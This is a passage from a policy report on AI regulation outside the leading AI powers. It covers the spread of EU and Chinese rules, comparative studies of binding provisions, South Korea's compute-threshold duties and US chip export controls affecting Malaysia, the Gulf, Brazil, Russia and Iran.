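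Other countries have copied little more of China's rules into their laws than of California's. Russia's check on a model's values is the clearest parallel. Cai and Guan identify three other channels for Chinese influence: cloud services from Huawei and Alibaba, open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and cooperation through BRICS and the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of digital projects abroad.

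Chinese open-weight models can spread the effects of Chinese rules abroad for the same reason Iradukunda expects European safeguards to spread. Chinese developers must test their public chatbots against the government's list of forbidden content. If they meet that requirement by training the model to avoid certain political subjects, someone who downloads it in Lima gets the same behaviour, although further training can remove much of it. If they use a separate filter on their own website, the downloaded model doesn't include that filter.

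### Fudan's four types of state

Cai and Guan explain what states borrow by comparing what they can do with what they want. They measure capability by infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions. They judge a government's aims from its strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships. This produces four main types:

- **Development-first** states use AI mainly for farming, health, education and public services. Kenya and Nigeria are examples.
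- **Rule-balancing** states keep their options open through guidance and regional cooperation. The main examples are Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, along with ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional organisation, as a whole.
- **Sovereignty-shaping** states have enough money, market size or diplomatic influence to promote rules of their own. Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates belong here.
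- **External-embedding** states have few regulators and little AI industry, and rely on templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies. Cai and Guan name Pacific and Caribbean states and some smaller Latin American economies.

They allow for mixed cases and expect states to change type. They also find that most governments combine several foreign models. A country might take its privacy law from Europe, its cloud services from the US, its networks from China and its ethical principles from UNESCO, leaving its regulators to deal with the contradictions.

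The typology explains governments' priorities better than it predicts their laws. It implies that development-first governments will be wary of rules that are expensive to comply with, yet Schwab and colleagues count the Kenyan and Nigerian bills among the most demanding in their sample. ASEAN prefers guidance, but Vietnam, a member, has passed one of the most comprehensive binding laws outside Europe. Brazil fits its type better, since its senators started from European categories and added their own rules on rights and copyright. Cai and Guan also expect states with weak institutions to be more likely to copy a foreign template in full. Peru changed the European rules considerably, although it ranks second to last in Schwab and colleagues' composite score for economic and institutional weight.

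The Fudan report's main contribution is that it considers what a state can afford before which law it prefers. Cai and Guan observe that many poorer countries care more about crop warnings, health services and digital identity than about catastrophic risks from frontier models. Such governments have little reason to copy the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, even if they are not hostile to Europe. Western surveys that count laws can miss these differences in priorities.

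The report also comes from a Chinese institution, and China is one of the competitors it describes. It warns that European rules may impose costs before a country has an AI industry, and it praises China for offering cheap infrastructure and open models. It acknowledges concerns about dependence on China but leaves them to "case-by-case evaluation". Even so, Cai and Guan admit that users cannot independently audit most "open" models, because developers keep the training data secret. This applies to Chinese models as well as Meta's.

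### What drafting records and text comparison could settle

The table's second column records similarities, and the evidence that they result from copying varies. It is strongest for Chile, whose government cited the EU Act when it presented its bill. Kazakhstan's risk-management article is so close to the European one that coincidence is unlikely. Researchers could strengthen the evidence for copying by comparing the Kazakh and Russian versions of the law with unofficial translations of the Act. An unusual phrase or mistake shared by the law and a translation would show which text the drafters used.

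Comparing texts works less well when an idea has several possible sources, such as the definition of an AI system that the EU largely shares with the OECD. Kazakhstan requires both a visible warning and a machine-readable mark on some AI-generated content, but European and Chinese rules also use both, so the overlap doesn't show which, if either, it copied. Comparing successive drafts can help. If "systemic risk" entered Brazil's bill only after EU negotiators had agreed on their version, the EU is a more likely source.

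Drafts alone don't show why legislators left something out. To learn why Vietnam dropped the model duties in its October 2025 draft, researchers would need committee minutes, comments from ministries and companies, or interviews. These sources could show whether officials feared American retaliation, doubted their own capacity or wanted to protect Vietnamese developers.

The dispute over splitting compliance depends on what companies do, so none of this would settle it. Researchers could test what companies do by sending the same requests to the same model from Paris, São Paulo and Hanoi, in the same languages and with the same type of account, and comparing the refusals. They could also ask a developer for its documentation as a business customer in each city. Similar refusals but different documents would suggest that Christoph is right about paperwork and Iradukunda is right about safeguards.

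## How much of this law binds the developers of frontier models

States outside the leading AI powers have borrowed many European categories but seldom attach binding duties for frontier developers to them. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions as they stood on 30 July 2026. Only the EU and South Korea had general laws that impose duties on developers based on their models' capabilities. No middle-income state in the study had such a law.

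### What the study counted

Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, decrees, official guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the EU. They kept 101 documents that define a class of general-purpose AI or respond to a danger specific to it, and found 382 relevant provisions in them. A provision is usually one section, so a long document can add many to the total, and the places with the most provisions do not always have the strongest duties.

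The study sorts provisions into four areas, and some provisions fall into more than one:

- **Risk assessment** covers duties to identify dangers to a whole sector or society.
- **Evaluation** covers measuring what a model does or checking claims about it.
- **Prohibitions** include any arrangements for noticing that someone has broken them.
- **Incident reporting** covers duties to notify someone after serious harm, such as a death or major damage to critical infrastructure.

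The researchers also recorded where they found no rule. Most trackers of AI law leave these entries blank, so readers can't tell whether a country has no rule or nobody looked for one. A researcher could enter a "confirmed absence" only after searching the country's gazettes, statute databases, decrees and ministry guidance with a fixed set of terms, and only if an outside expert reviewed the results without identifying another document. If the search was incomplete, the researcher marked the area as uncertain. South Africa has a confirmed absence in all four areas because the government never adopted its draft national policy, the only document that might have counted.

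The dataset contains 205 confirmed absences, but twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, so the absences can't all be gaps in a country's law as a whole. Many presumably record that a particular document lacked a particular kind of rule. The study's table of countries is therefore a better guide to national gaps than the total.

### Few provisions bind, and fewer bind developers

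Of the 382 provisions, only 85 (22%) are in binding law, and almost half are recommendations. Words such as "must" are a poor guide to legal force, because most of the 94 provisions that use them are in guidance, strategies or unpassed bills.

The binding documents are also less precise about what they cover. Of the 20 in the study, only five define general-purpose AI or a similar class, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones. A developer may therefore have to guess whether a statute with penalties applies to its product, even when a non-binding strategy defines that product carefully.

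Ten of the risk assessment provisions are binding: five in South Korea, three in Brazil, and one each in the EU and Australia. Only the South Korean and EU provisions apply to model developers. Brazil's apply to courts that use AI and to people who distribute synthetic campaign material, and Australia's applies to suppliers of internet services. Of all the risk assessment provisions, fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the assessment to an authority. In most other cases, it stays with the organisation that wrote it.

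Only six of the 136 evaluation provisions are in binding law. Of the 136, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 for assessment by an independent third party, and some allow either. Together, the documents name sixteen kinds of test and check, but most do not set a benchmark or define failure. A company could comply with many of them by running a test and releasing the model whatever the result.

Of the 127 prohibitions the study found, 90 ban a use of AI, 24 a capability, and 13 a harmful result. A ban on using AI to impersonate a candidate applies to the person who makes the fake video, and the authorities can enforce it only afterwards, whereas a ban on models that can copy themselves without permission would apply to the developer, who could test for that ability before release. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, but only a fifth of the bans on capabilities are. None of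 the 127 sets a measurable level of capability at which it takes effect, and 56% do not specify who should detect a breach.

Incident reporting is the weakest area, with 27 provisions. Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three provisions state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third, which allows 72 hours, is in the resolution on AI in Brazil's courts. Nine of the 27 apply to providers, but only three of those, all European, are binding. The study concludes that outside the EU no provider has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

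That conclusion holds for the twenty jurisdictions but not worldwide, because Vietnam's law has such a duty. The law might not have met the study's criteria for inclusion because it covers AI systems in general, but it still requires foreign companies that offer a chatbot in Vietnam to report serious incidents.

### Middle-income and rich jurisdictions

Six of the twenty jurisdictions are middle-income countries: Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. Brazil has 18 binding provisions, second only to the EU's 26. India has one, in its rules for online intermediaries. Peru's provisions are in criminal law. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa have none.

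The rich jurisdictions vary just as widely, so a country's wealth is a poor predictor of whether it has passed binding rules. Britain has 12 binding provisions and South Korea eight, while Israel, Japan and Switzerland have none. France and Germany have none of their own and rely on EU law. Chile, which is high-income but has much in common with Brazil, has only a bill.

In most countries, rich or not, the binding rules apply to someone other than the developer. Brazil's rules cover courts, election campaigns and crimes, with a narrow exception in which its electoral court bars AI providers from recommending candidates. All 12 British provisions are in two statutes, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Middle-income states and nearly all the rich countries in the study are behind the EU and South Korea on this point.

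The middle-income states stand out more for their proposals. Outside the EU and South Korea, all mandatory wording on risk assessment comes from the bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. Schwab and colleagues write that these bills would together require providers to assess risks, carry out evaluations and report incidents. Their own table contradicts this, since it lists no reporting duty for Chile or Nigeria. Kenya's only provision on reporting is a promise in its national strategy to set up a channel. Only Brazil's bill would impose all three duties.

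The paper asks whether countries with smaller AI industries tend to propose stricter rules, but says its data cannot answer the question. If they do, a simple explanation would be that a government with no large developers at home has fewer companies to offend. Any such pattern would apply only to proposals, since none of the four bills has passed.

### What the counts leave out

The study omits Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Russia and Iran. The first three have binding AI laws, so including them could have raised the share of binding provisions. Adding them would probably not have changed the main finding about evaluation, because none of these laws requires frontier developers in general to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Russia checks models that seek special status, but only for legality and values.

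Schwab and colleagues also excluded defence and national security. AI laws often exempt these fields, and governments may not publish the rules that apply instead, so the researchers could not have known whether a rule was secret or did not exist. The exclusion is sensible for a count, but it weakens the evidence on catastrophic risk, because a government worried about AI-assisted attacks might well act through its defence ministry or intelligence services.

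The study is also limited to what documents require and does not record what companies do. Japan has no binding provisions, but an expert there told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Chile's consumer agency recommended openness about AI, and chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves, despite initial resistance from industry. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. In such cases, the 22% figure understates the pressure on companies.

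The figure can also overstate how much is binding, because some sections of a statute encourage conduct without requiring it. The analysis counts the resolution on Brazil's courts as binding law, but the study's bibliography labels it soft law, so some of Brazil's 18 binding provisions may be misclassified. The four areas also come partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. The study acknowledges this last problem and describes itself as a working paper.

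### A broader count of 135 countries

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, by Adams and colleagues, scores 135 governments on whether they protect people from harm by AI. Its 17 main indicators cover inclusion, ethics and sustainability, work, safety, and the state's own use of AI. The index does not assess AI companies, so it cannot show whether a law binds a frontier developer.

In its best-known comparison, binding instruments covered 22% of cases in the Global South and 58% in the Global North. A case is a policy area, such as children's safety or workers' rights, in which a country already has an active framework of some kind. A country with frameworks in ten areas, only two of them binding, contributes ten cases, and two count as binding. Areas where it has done nothing are not counted. The 22% is therefore not the share of southern countries with an AI law, and it matches the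 22% in Schwab and colleagues' study only by coincidence.

The EU's AI Act accounts for roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the index's first edition. It applies in 27 member states, so a single EU decision can improve the record of many northern countries at once. The gap between North and South therefore partly reflects the difference between EU members and all other countries.

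The data end on 30 September 2025, before Peru's regulation and the laws of Vietnam, Kazakhstan and South Korea took effect, and before the EU decided to delay its high-risk rules. The southern figure may be higher now, and part of the northern figure may rest on rules that do not yet apply.

Vilas Dhar argues in the index's foreword that southern governments lack bargaining power, not imagination or legal skill. On this view, a state hesitates to bind companies whose technology it depends on and cannot replace. The argument fits the absence of duties on foreign developers better than it fits the wider shortage of binding law. A government doesn't need leverage over OpenAI to make its own ministries disclose the algorithms they use, yet fewer than one in five of the 135 governments in the index do so. Only 28 have set up independent oversight bodies.

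### South Korea's three conditions

Among the non-EU jurisdictions in the mapping study, South Korea has gone furthest in binding frontier developers. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies whose AI systems exceed a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

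Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that the law also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. A foreign company without an office in South Korea must appoint a representative there if it meets certain criteria. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) lists the criteria in the draft decree, any one of which would be enough: annual revenue above 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI service revenue above 10 billion won, an average of more than a million daily Korean users over three months, or an order to correct a problem after a serious safety incident. The company is liable if its representative fails to carry out its duties.

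The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, taking into account the American standard, which is the same. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the government's legislative notice, gives only this number. According to Schwab and colleagues, under the decree that took effect, a model must meet three conditions: it reaches this threshold, it is state of the art, and its potential effects are severe enough.

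In the EU, a model that passes 10^25 operations falls under the heavier duties unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. In South Korea, a model that passes 10^26 must also meet the two further conditions to fall into the regulated class, and it can leave that class later, once better models have overtaken it. The Korean class should therefore stay fairly small without regular changes to the threshold, whereas the EU's fixed threshold covers more and more models.

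The Korean design also has drawbacks. A developer can calculate its training computation in advance, but it may disagree with the ministry about what counts as state of the art or severe. The extra conditions exclude large models that have become ordinary, but they don't bring in an efficient model that matches the best ones with half the training computation.

ITIF objects to any compute threshold because training computation does not reliably predict what a model can do, and small changes after training can greatly increase its impact. It would rather have the country's AI safety institute test models in use. The severity condition partly answers this objection because it takes effects into account as well as computation, but the point about changes after training still holds. However, testing only after deployment would miss dangers that appear during development, and would come too late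 for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The duties are weakly enforced compared with the EU's. The ministry can inspect companies and order them to stop breaking the law, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. APAA (2026), an association of patent attorneys in Asia, noted in June that companies also have a one-year grace period. Schwab and colleagues found that the act names no catastrophic danger, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. It also does not create a channel for reporting serious incidents, although a draft notice out for consultation when they wrote may partly fill that gap.

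### Does Korean law require evaluation?

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether South Korea, like the EU, requires developers to evaluate their models. They write in the abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a binding requirement, but in the body of the study they list both Article 55(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of the Korean act as provisions that apply to developers.

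The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates the title of Article 30 as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", whereas it translates that of Article 32 as "Obligation to ensure AI safety". According to ITIF, Article 30 has the government support voluntary checks by providing information, administrative assistance and money for smaller companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust-based Foundations* also describes government support for voluntary verification by organisations.

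The article's third paragraph comes closest to imposing a duty on companies. Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, written by lawyers at the Korean firm Lee & Ko, says that companies offering high-impact AI "should also endeavor" to have it verified and certified beforehand, which requires an effort at most. The paper's list of duties that the ministry can investigate does not include certification.

The paragraph also covers high-impact AI rather than frontier models as a class. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and are used in listed fields, such as energy, medical devices, hiring and lending. A hospital's diagnostic software could qualify, but a frontier model would not qualify just because it was powerful.

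South Korean developers above the threshold must assess risks under Article 32, and they could hardly do that well without testing their models. But the study counts that duty as risk assessment, not evaluation. With Article 30 removed, only one of the 136 evaluation provisions, a European one, legally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The researchers had no proficient reader of Korean and relied on AI-assisted translation with later checks, which may explain the mistake.

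### Two models under five laws

Two examples show how much depends on the number a legislature chooses and on what it measures. Take a small language model with one billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training takes

6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 operations, roughly 80,000 times the compute used to train this model. To reach it, a developer would have to train the model on about 1,700 trillion tokens. The European Commission's working test for general-purpose models is 10^23 operations, about 800 times what this model used, so even the basic duties for providers would not normally apply.

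Training a model with 500 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 5 × 10^25 operations, which is five times the European threshold but half the Korean and Californian ones.

| Law | What decides | 1.2 × 10^20 operations | 5 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Not covered by the model duties | Presumed to carry systemic risk |
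| South Korea | At least 10^26 operations, state of the art and severe effects | Outside the class | Outside the class |
| California | More than 10^26 operations | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| Russia | At least one billion parameters, a wide range of tasks and performance comparable to people's | Large enough; performance uncertain | Large enough; likely to qualify |
| Vietnam | What the finished system does | Depends on use | Depends on use |

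In the EU, the developer of the larger model must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties for systemic risk, unless it successfully disputes the classification.

The same developer has no comparable duty for this model in South Korea, where a model must meet all three conditions to fall within the class. A model that fails the first is excluded, however advanced or dangerous it is. The developer must still label AI-generated content for Korean users, as it would for a much smaller model. In California, the developer would not have to publish a safety framework for this model even if it earned billions of dollars a year. If it also has a model above 10^26 operations, the Californian duties apply because of that model.

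Russia's law measures model size in parameters rather than operations, so the small model just meets the size condition and the large one easily exceeds it. Neither model gains safety duties by qualifying, because those duties apply only to sovereign and national models. From March 2027, the government can exclude the larger model from reserved uses if it is foreign, without examining what it can do.

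Vietnam's law has no threshold, and its duties depend on the system built on the model. A chatbot's provider has the same labelling and reporting duties whichever of the two models it runs on. The high-risk duties begin only if someone builds either model into a listed system, such as one for a hospital. Until then, Vietnamese law does not require the developer of the larger model to check whether the model could help someone attack a hospital.

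## Chips and data centres: who controls the computing power

Frontier models need chips, electricity and buildings, and more and more of these are in states outside the leading AI powers. Hosting them could give a government influence that its AI law does not, since a Vietnamese regulator, for example, cannot enter an American laboratory. So far the United States has most of that influence, because its export law applies to the best chips wherever they are.

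### Why chips are easier to control than models

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, each costing tens of thousands of dollars, and as much electricity as a city. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A government with power over one of these companies can restrict every buyer further down the supply chain. The United States does this by claiming authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

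Export rules measure chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2022, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The strictest American controls start at a TPP of 4,800.

Manufacturers can also trace chips, either through shipping records or by timing how quickly a chip replies to a server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a request and gets the chip's reply within two milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays. Nvidia introduced location software in late 2025, but customers can choose whether to use it.

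### Where the capacity is and who owns it

Counts of data centres are the easiest figures to find, but they are a poor guide to AI computing power, since a room of email servers counts the same as a campus with 100,000 chips. Cai and Guan cite a commercial directory that lists 4,438 data centres in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and Britain, 369 in China and about 260 in all of Africa. They also cite Stanford's AI Index, which puts the American total above 5,400. The directory lists fewer data centres in China than in Germany, although China has far more AI computing power.

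The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI chip clusters and China 15%, with about a tenth elsewhere. These shares are approximate because the dataset covered only a minority of the world's clusters and construction has been rapid since.

Spending gives a better idea of who owns the new capacity. According to bne IntelliNews, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta expected to invest $635 billion to $665 billion in 2026, while all Russian companies together had $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for AI hardware. The American figure covers more than chips, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Some of the American money goes abroad, including to a $15 billion Google project in Malaysia that adds computing power there without giving Malaysians ownership of it.

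### American chip rules since January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including South Korea, could buy chips largely without limits. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusals. Every other country, including Brazil, India, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and the Gulf monarchies, had an ordinary cap of about 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to some 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

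Buyers in the middle tier could get more computing power by accepting security conditions. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the framework aimed to give the most advanced models and large chip clusters to destinations willing to adopt safety and security measures. It would thus have rewarded good safeguards with access to computing power, though mainly safeguards against theft and diversion to China.

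Industry and allied governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration promised a replacement and meanwhile negotiated with individual governments, starting that week in the Gulf.

After the withdrawal in May 2025, exporters were unsure whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still needed a licence to buy advanced chips, as it had since 2023. Quartz (2026) reported that this uncertainty may have allowed Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

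That guidance dealt with buying chips, but a Chinese company could also rent time on chips that a Malaysian company owned. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers renting. BIS's announcement, BIS (2026), gives the aim as stopping companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

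- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo.
- Data centres that share work across a network count as one. The duty also applies if an operator changes how it uses chips that it already has.
- Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
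- Advanced chips for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence, with an exclusion for buyers that have an American headquarters or parent.

The embargoed countries include Russia and Iran as well as China, so a Russian bank renting chips in Johor counts towards the threshold too.

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. For 16-bit arithmetic it allows

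12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17.

Training runs typically achieve perhaps 40% of that peak, or 3 × 10^17 operations per second. At this rate, a training run of 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would take a little over a year, and one of 10^26 would take more than ten. The rule therefore covers data centres far too small to train a frontier model for a Chinese customer in a reasonable time. It also covers companies that only want to run existing models for many users. An exception for commercial recommender systems may exempt some of the data centres behind shopping and video apps.

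American policy has loosened in some respects. BIS previously presumed it would refuse sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but since January 2026 it has considered them case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States, customer checks and safeguards on remote access. Outside states have had to plan data centres, which take years to build and pay off, around a policy that has changed direction several times in two years.

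### The order that withdrew two models

Chips already installed in a data centre keep working when export policy changes, unless the owner has to stop certain uses. Customers who use a model over the internet can lose access the same day. The June 2026 export directive cut foreign customers off from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable for 19 days.

The directive depended on citizenship, so a customer in Brazil could not have avoided it by using a server in São Paulo or by opening an office in Texas for its Brazilian staff. Companies could switch to Anthropic's older models or another developer's, so the order probably damaged confidence more than daily work, though companies that had built a product around Fable had the most to lose.

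The 2025 framework included a control on the parameters of advanced closed models. BIS never enforced this control and formally removed it in November 2026. The removal gives foreign users little reassurance, because in June the Commerce Department had restricted two models by issuing an order to one company, without using a general licensing system for models.

### Malaysia's permit rule and its limits

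Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that the country has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That exceeds peninsular Malaysia's peak electricity demand in 2024, so much of it must be capacity that operators have reserved but not yet built. One of Mustaffa's sources said that operators sign large electricity contracts early to lock in the price, and that some had set aside half of the capacity for Chinese clients.

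On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, announced that all American AI chips leaving or passing through the country need a permit (MITI, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). The legal text is much narrower (MITI, *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025*, 2025). A company must notify the ministry 30 days ahead only if it knows or has reason to suspect that someone will use the chips in connection with weapons of mass destruction, or in dealings with people involved in making them. If the ministry lets the shipment proceed, the company must then apply for a permit and attach a re-export licence from the country the chips came from.

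A trader sending H100s to a Chinese company that builds chatbots might have no reason to suspect a weapons programme, and would then have no duty to notify. For this reason, Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* questions how much scrutiny such sales will get. It also notes that the directive mirrors the American definition of controlled chips, including the 4,800 TPP threshold. But Malaysia attached that definition to a different trigger, so its rule would not stop most of the trade that worries Washington.

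MITI called the measure a stopgap while it considered adding the chips to Malaysia's main list of strategic goods, which would require a permit regardless of the suspected use. A year later, it had not added them. The World Trade Organization's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), a database entry that Malaysia notified in July 2026, still describes the chips as "unlisted" goods.

The American rule forced the Malaysian government to do more. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related entities, three of them listed under Malaysia. The ministry had Malaysia's investment agency tell data centre operators not to host or serve any of the seven. Customs officers are helping to review past shipments for illegal re-exports, according to Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI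 chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, cites bankers who said that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled several days before the rule was published.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, would let the United States require American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the US market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He rejected any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. His position concerns factories more than data centres. Malaysia cannot exempt a data centre from the American licensing rule, because whoever supplies the chips must obtain the licence. The Straits Times' *Malaysian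 PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that on 6 December he asked two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the effects, and that tens of thousands of jobs may be at stake.

Singapore, a richer host with closer ties to Washington, is under the same licence requirement. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their links with the country to evade other countries' laws.

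### Chips in exchange for conditions: the Gulf, Kazakhstan and Brazil

The Gulf states have bargained with money and energy. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, several times that of all the data centres in Russia. In return, the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres and to align their national security rules more closely with Washington's, including rules to prevent the diversion of chips. American companies were to operate much of the computing power.

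In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each company's allowance, measured in total processing performance, exceeded what the abandoned framework would ordinarily have allowed an entire middle-tier country over three years. The department made approval conditional on strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish them in full. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment from its systems to win American trust.

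These conditions protect chips and model parameters from China. Good physical security also reduces catastrophic risk by making it harder for a criminal group to steal a model. But the announcements do not oblige G42 or Humain to report what their customers train or to test the resulting models for dangerous capabilities.

Kazakhstan has bought on a smaller scale. In July 2025 it opened a state supercomputer that uses Nvidia H200 chips and was built with help from Presight, a G42 company. During President Tokayev's visit to Washington that November, it announced an agreement for Nvidia chips reportedly worth $2 billion. The agreement is a framework for future purchases, so its value does not indicate how many chips have arrived. The November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Kazakhstan, Vietnam, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Tokayev's government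 was free to join China's AI organisation, as it did in July, but it needs continued US approval to enlarge its supercomputers.

Brazil tried to secure computing power for its own users from foreign investment in data centres. In September 2025 President Lula issued a provisional measure creating Redata, a tax regime that suspended federal taxes on servers and other data-centre equipment. In return, companies had to use clean energy, meet a limit on water use, spend on research in Brazil and offer at least 10% of their capacity to the domestic market. The capacity requirement responds to a common complaint that host countries supply land, water and electricity for computing that serves customers elsewhere. However, it does not guarantee a low price, and a large Brazilian bank could take all the reserved capacity, leaving none for universities.

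A provisional measure takes effect immediately but lapses if Congress does not convert it into law, and this one expired in February 2026. Legislators took up the incentives in a separate bill, which Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the AI bill's rapporteur, wanted Congress to prioritise.

The November rule complicates Brazil's plan. Google can bring advanced chips to São Paulo under the exclusion for American companies if the exporter reports the shipment, but a Brazilian cloud company must wait for a licence. Redata's tax break would be worth more to the company whose chips arrive on time. American export policy could thus increase the computing power located in Brazil while reducing the amount that Brazilians own.

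### Russia and Iran

Russian companies have been unable to buy Nvidia's best chips legally since 2022, and for a time they got them through intermediaries in other countries. Citing Novaya Gazeta Europe, bne IntelliNews reports that this grey market has shrunk from thousands of servers in 2024 to a few dozen in 2026. It adds that Nvidia can locate chips in Russia by measuring network delay and then block them. Locating chips this way is technically plausible, but Nvidia has publicly denied building remote kill switches into its chips, so the decline more likely has other causes, such as tighter checks on intermediaries.

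Chinese chipmakers serve Chinese customers first, so Russian buyers wait years, and a Russian AI chip from Baikal is expected only around 2029 or 2030. Russia's data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, about the same as xAI's campus near Memphis, which already runs at 1.3 gigawatts. Utilities around Moscow, where most Russian developers work, are refusing to connect new data centres. These shortages help explain why Russian developers build on models Alibaba has already trained.

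Much less is known about Iran's computing power. American law bans nearly all exports of advanced technology to Iran, so any recent Nvidia chips there must have come through intermediaries, and nobody has published a reliable count. Iran's best-known public machine, the 2021 Simorgh supercomputer, had an announced speed of 0.56 petaflops. A single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has about the same theoretical speed at the high-precision arithmetic normally used to rate supercomputers. Iran may have acquired more computing power since, but a country starting from that level could adapt an open-weight model far more easily than train a frontier one.

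### Whether more hosts mean weaker control

One worry is that each new country that hosts data centres gives smugglers another customs service and company register to exploit. There is some evidence for this in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies rented the use of chips they could not import, and where the blacklisted Megaspeed entities were spread across Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

But weak rules in host countries caused only part of the trouble. The worst uncertainty began in Washington, when the Trump administration dropped one rule without having another ready. The American restriction now applies to a chip through every resale and change of use, so a careless host country makes it harder to enforce but doesn't remove it. Who runs a data centre probably matters more than how many countries have one. If Microsoft and Google run sites in thirty countries, both companies still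 answer to the US government, whereas thirty independent operators with obscure owners would be far harder to supervise.

The argument is stronger for catastrophic risk than for smuggling. Because the duty under the November rule depends on what suppliers and operators know, they have to find out where a customer's parent company is based, but not what the customer is training. A German or Malaysian company could rent chips in Johor to develop a model for designing viruses without reaching the rule's threshold. But outside hosts are no laxer on this point than the US federal government, which dropped its own reporting requirement for large training runs along with Biden's executive order on AI.

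### What a host could inspect

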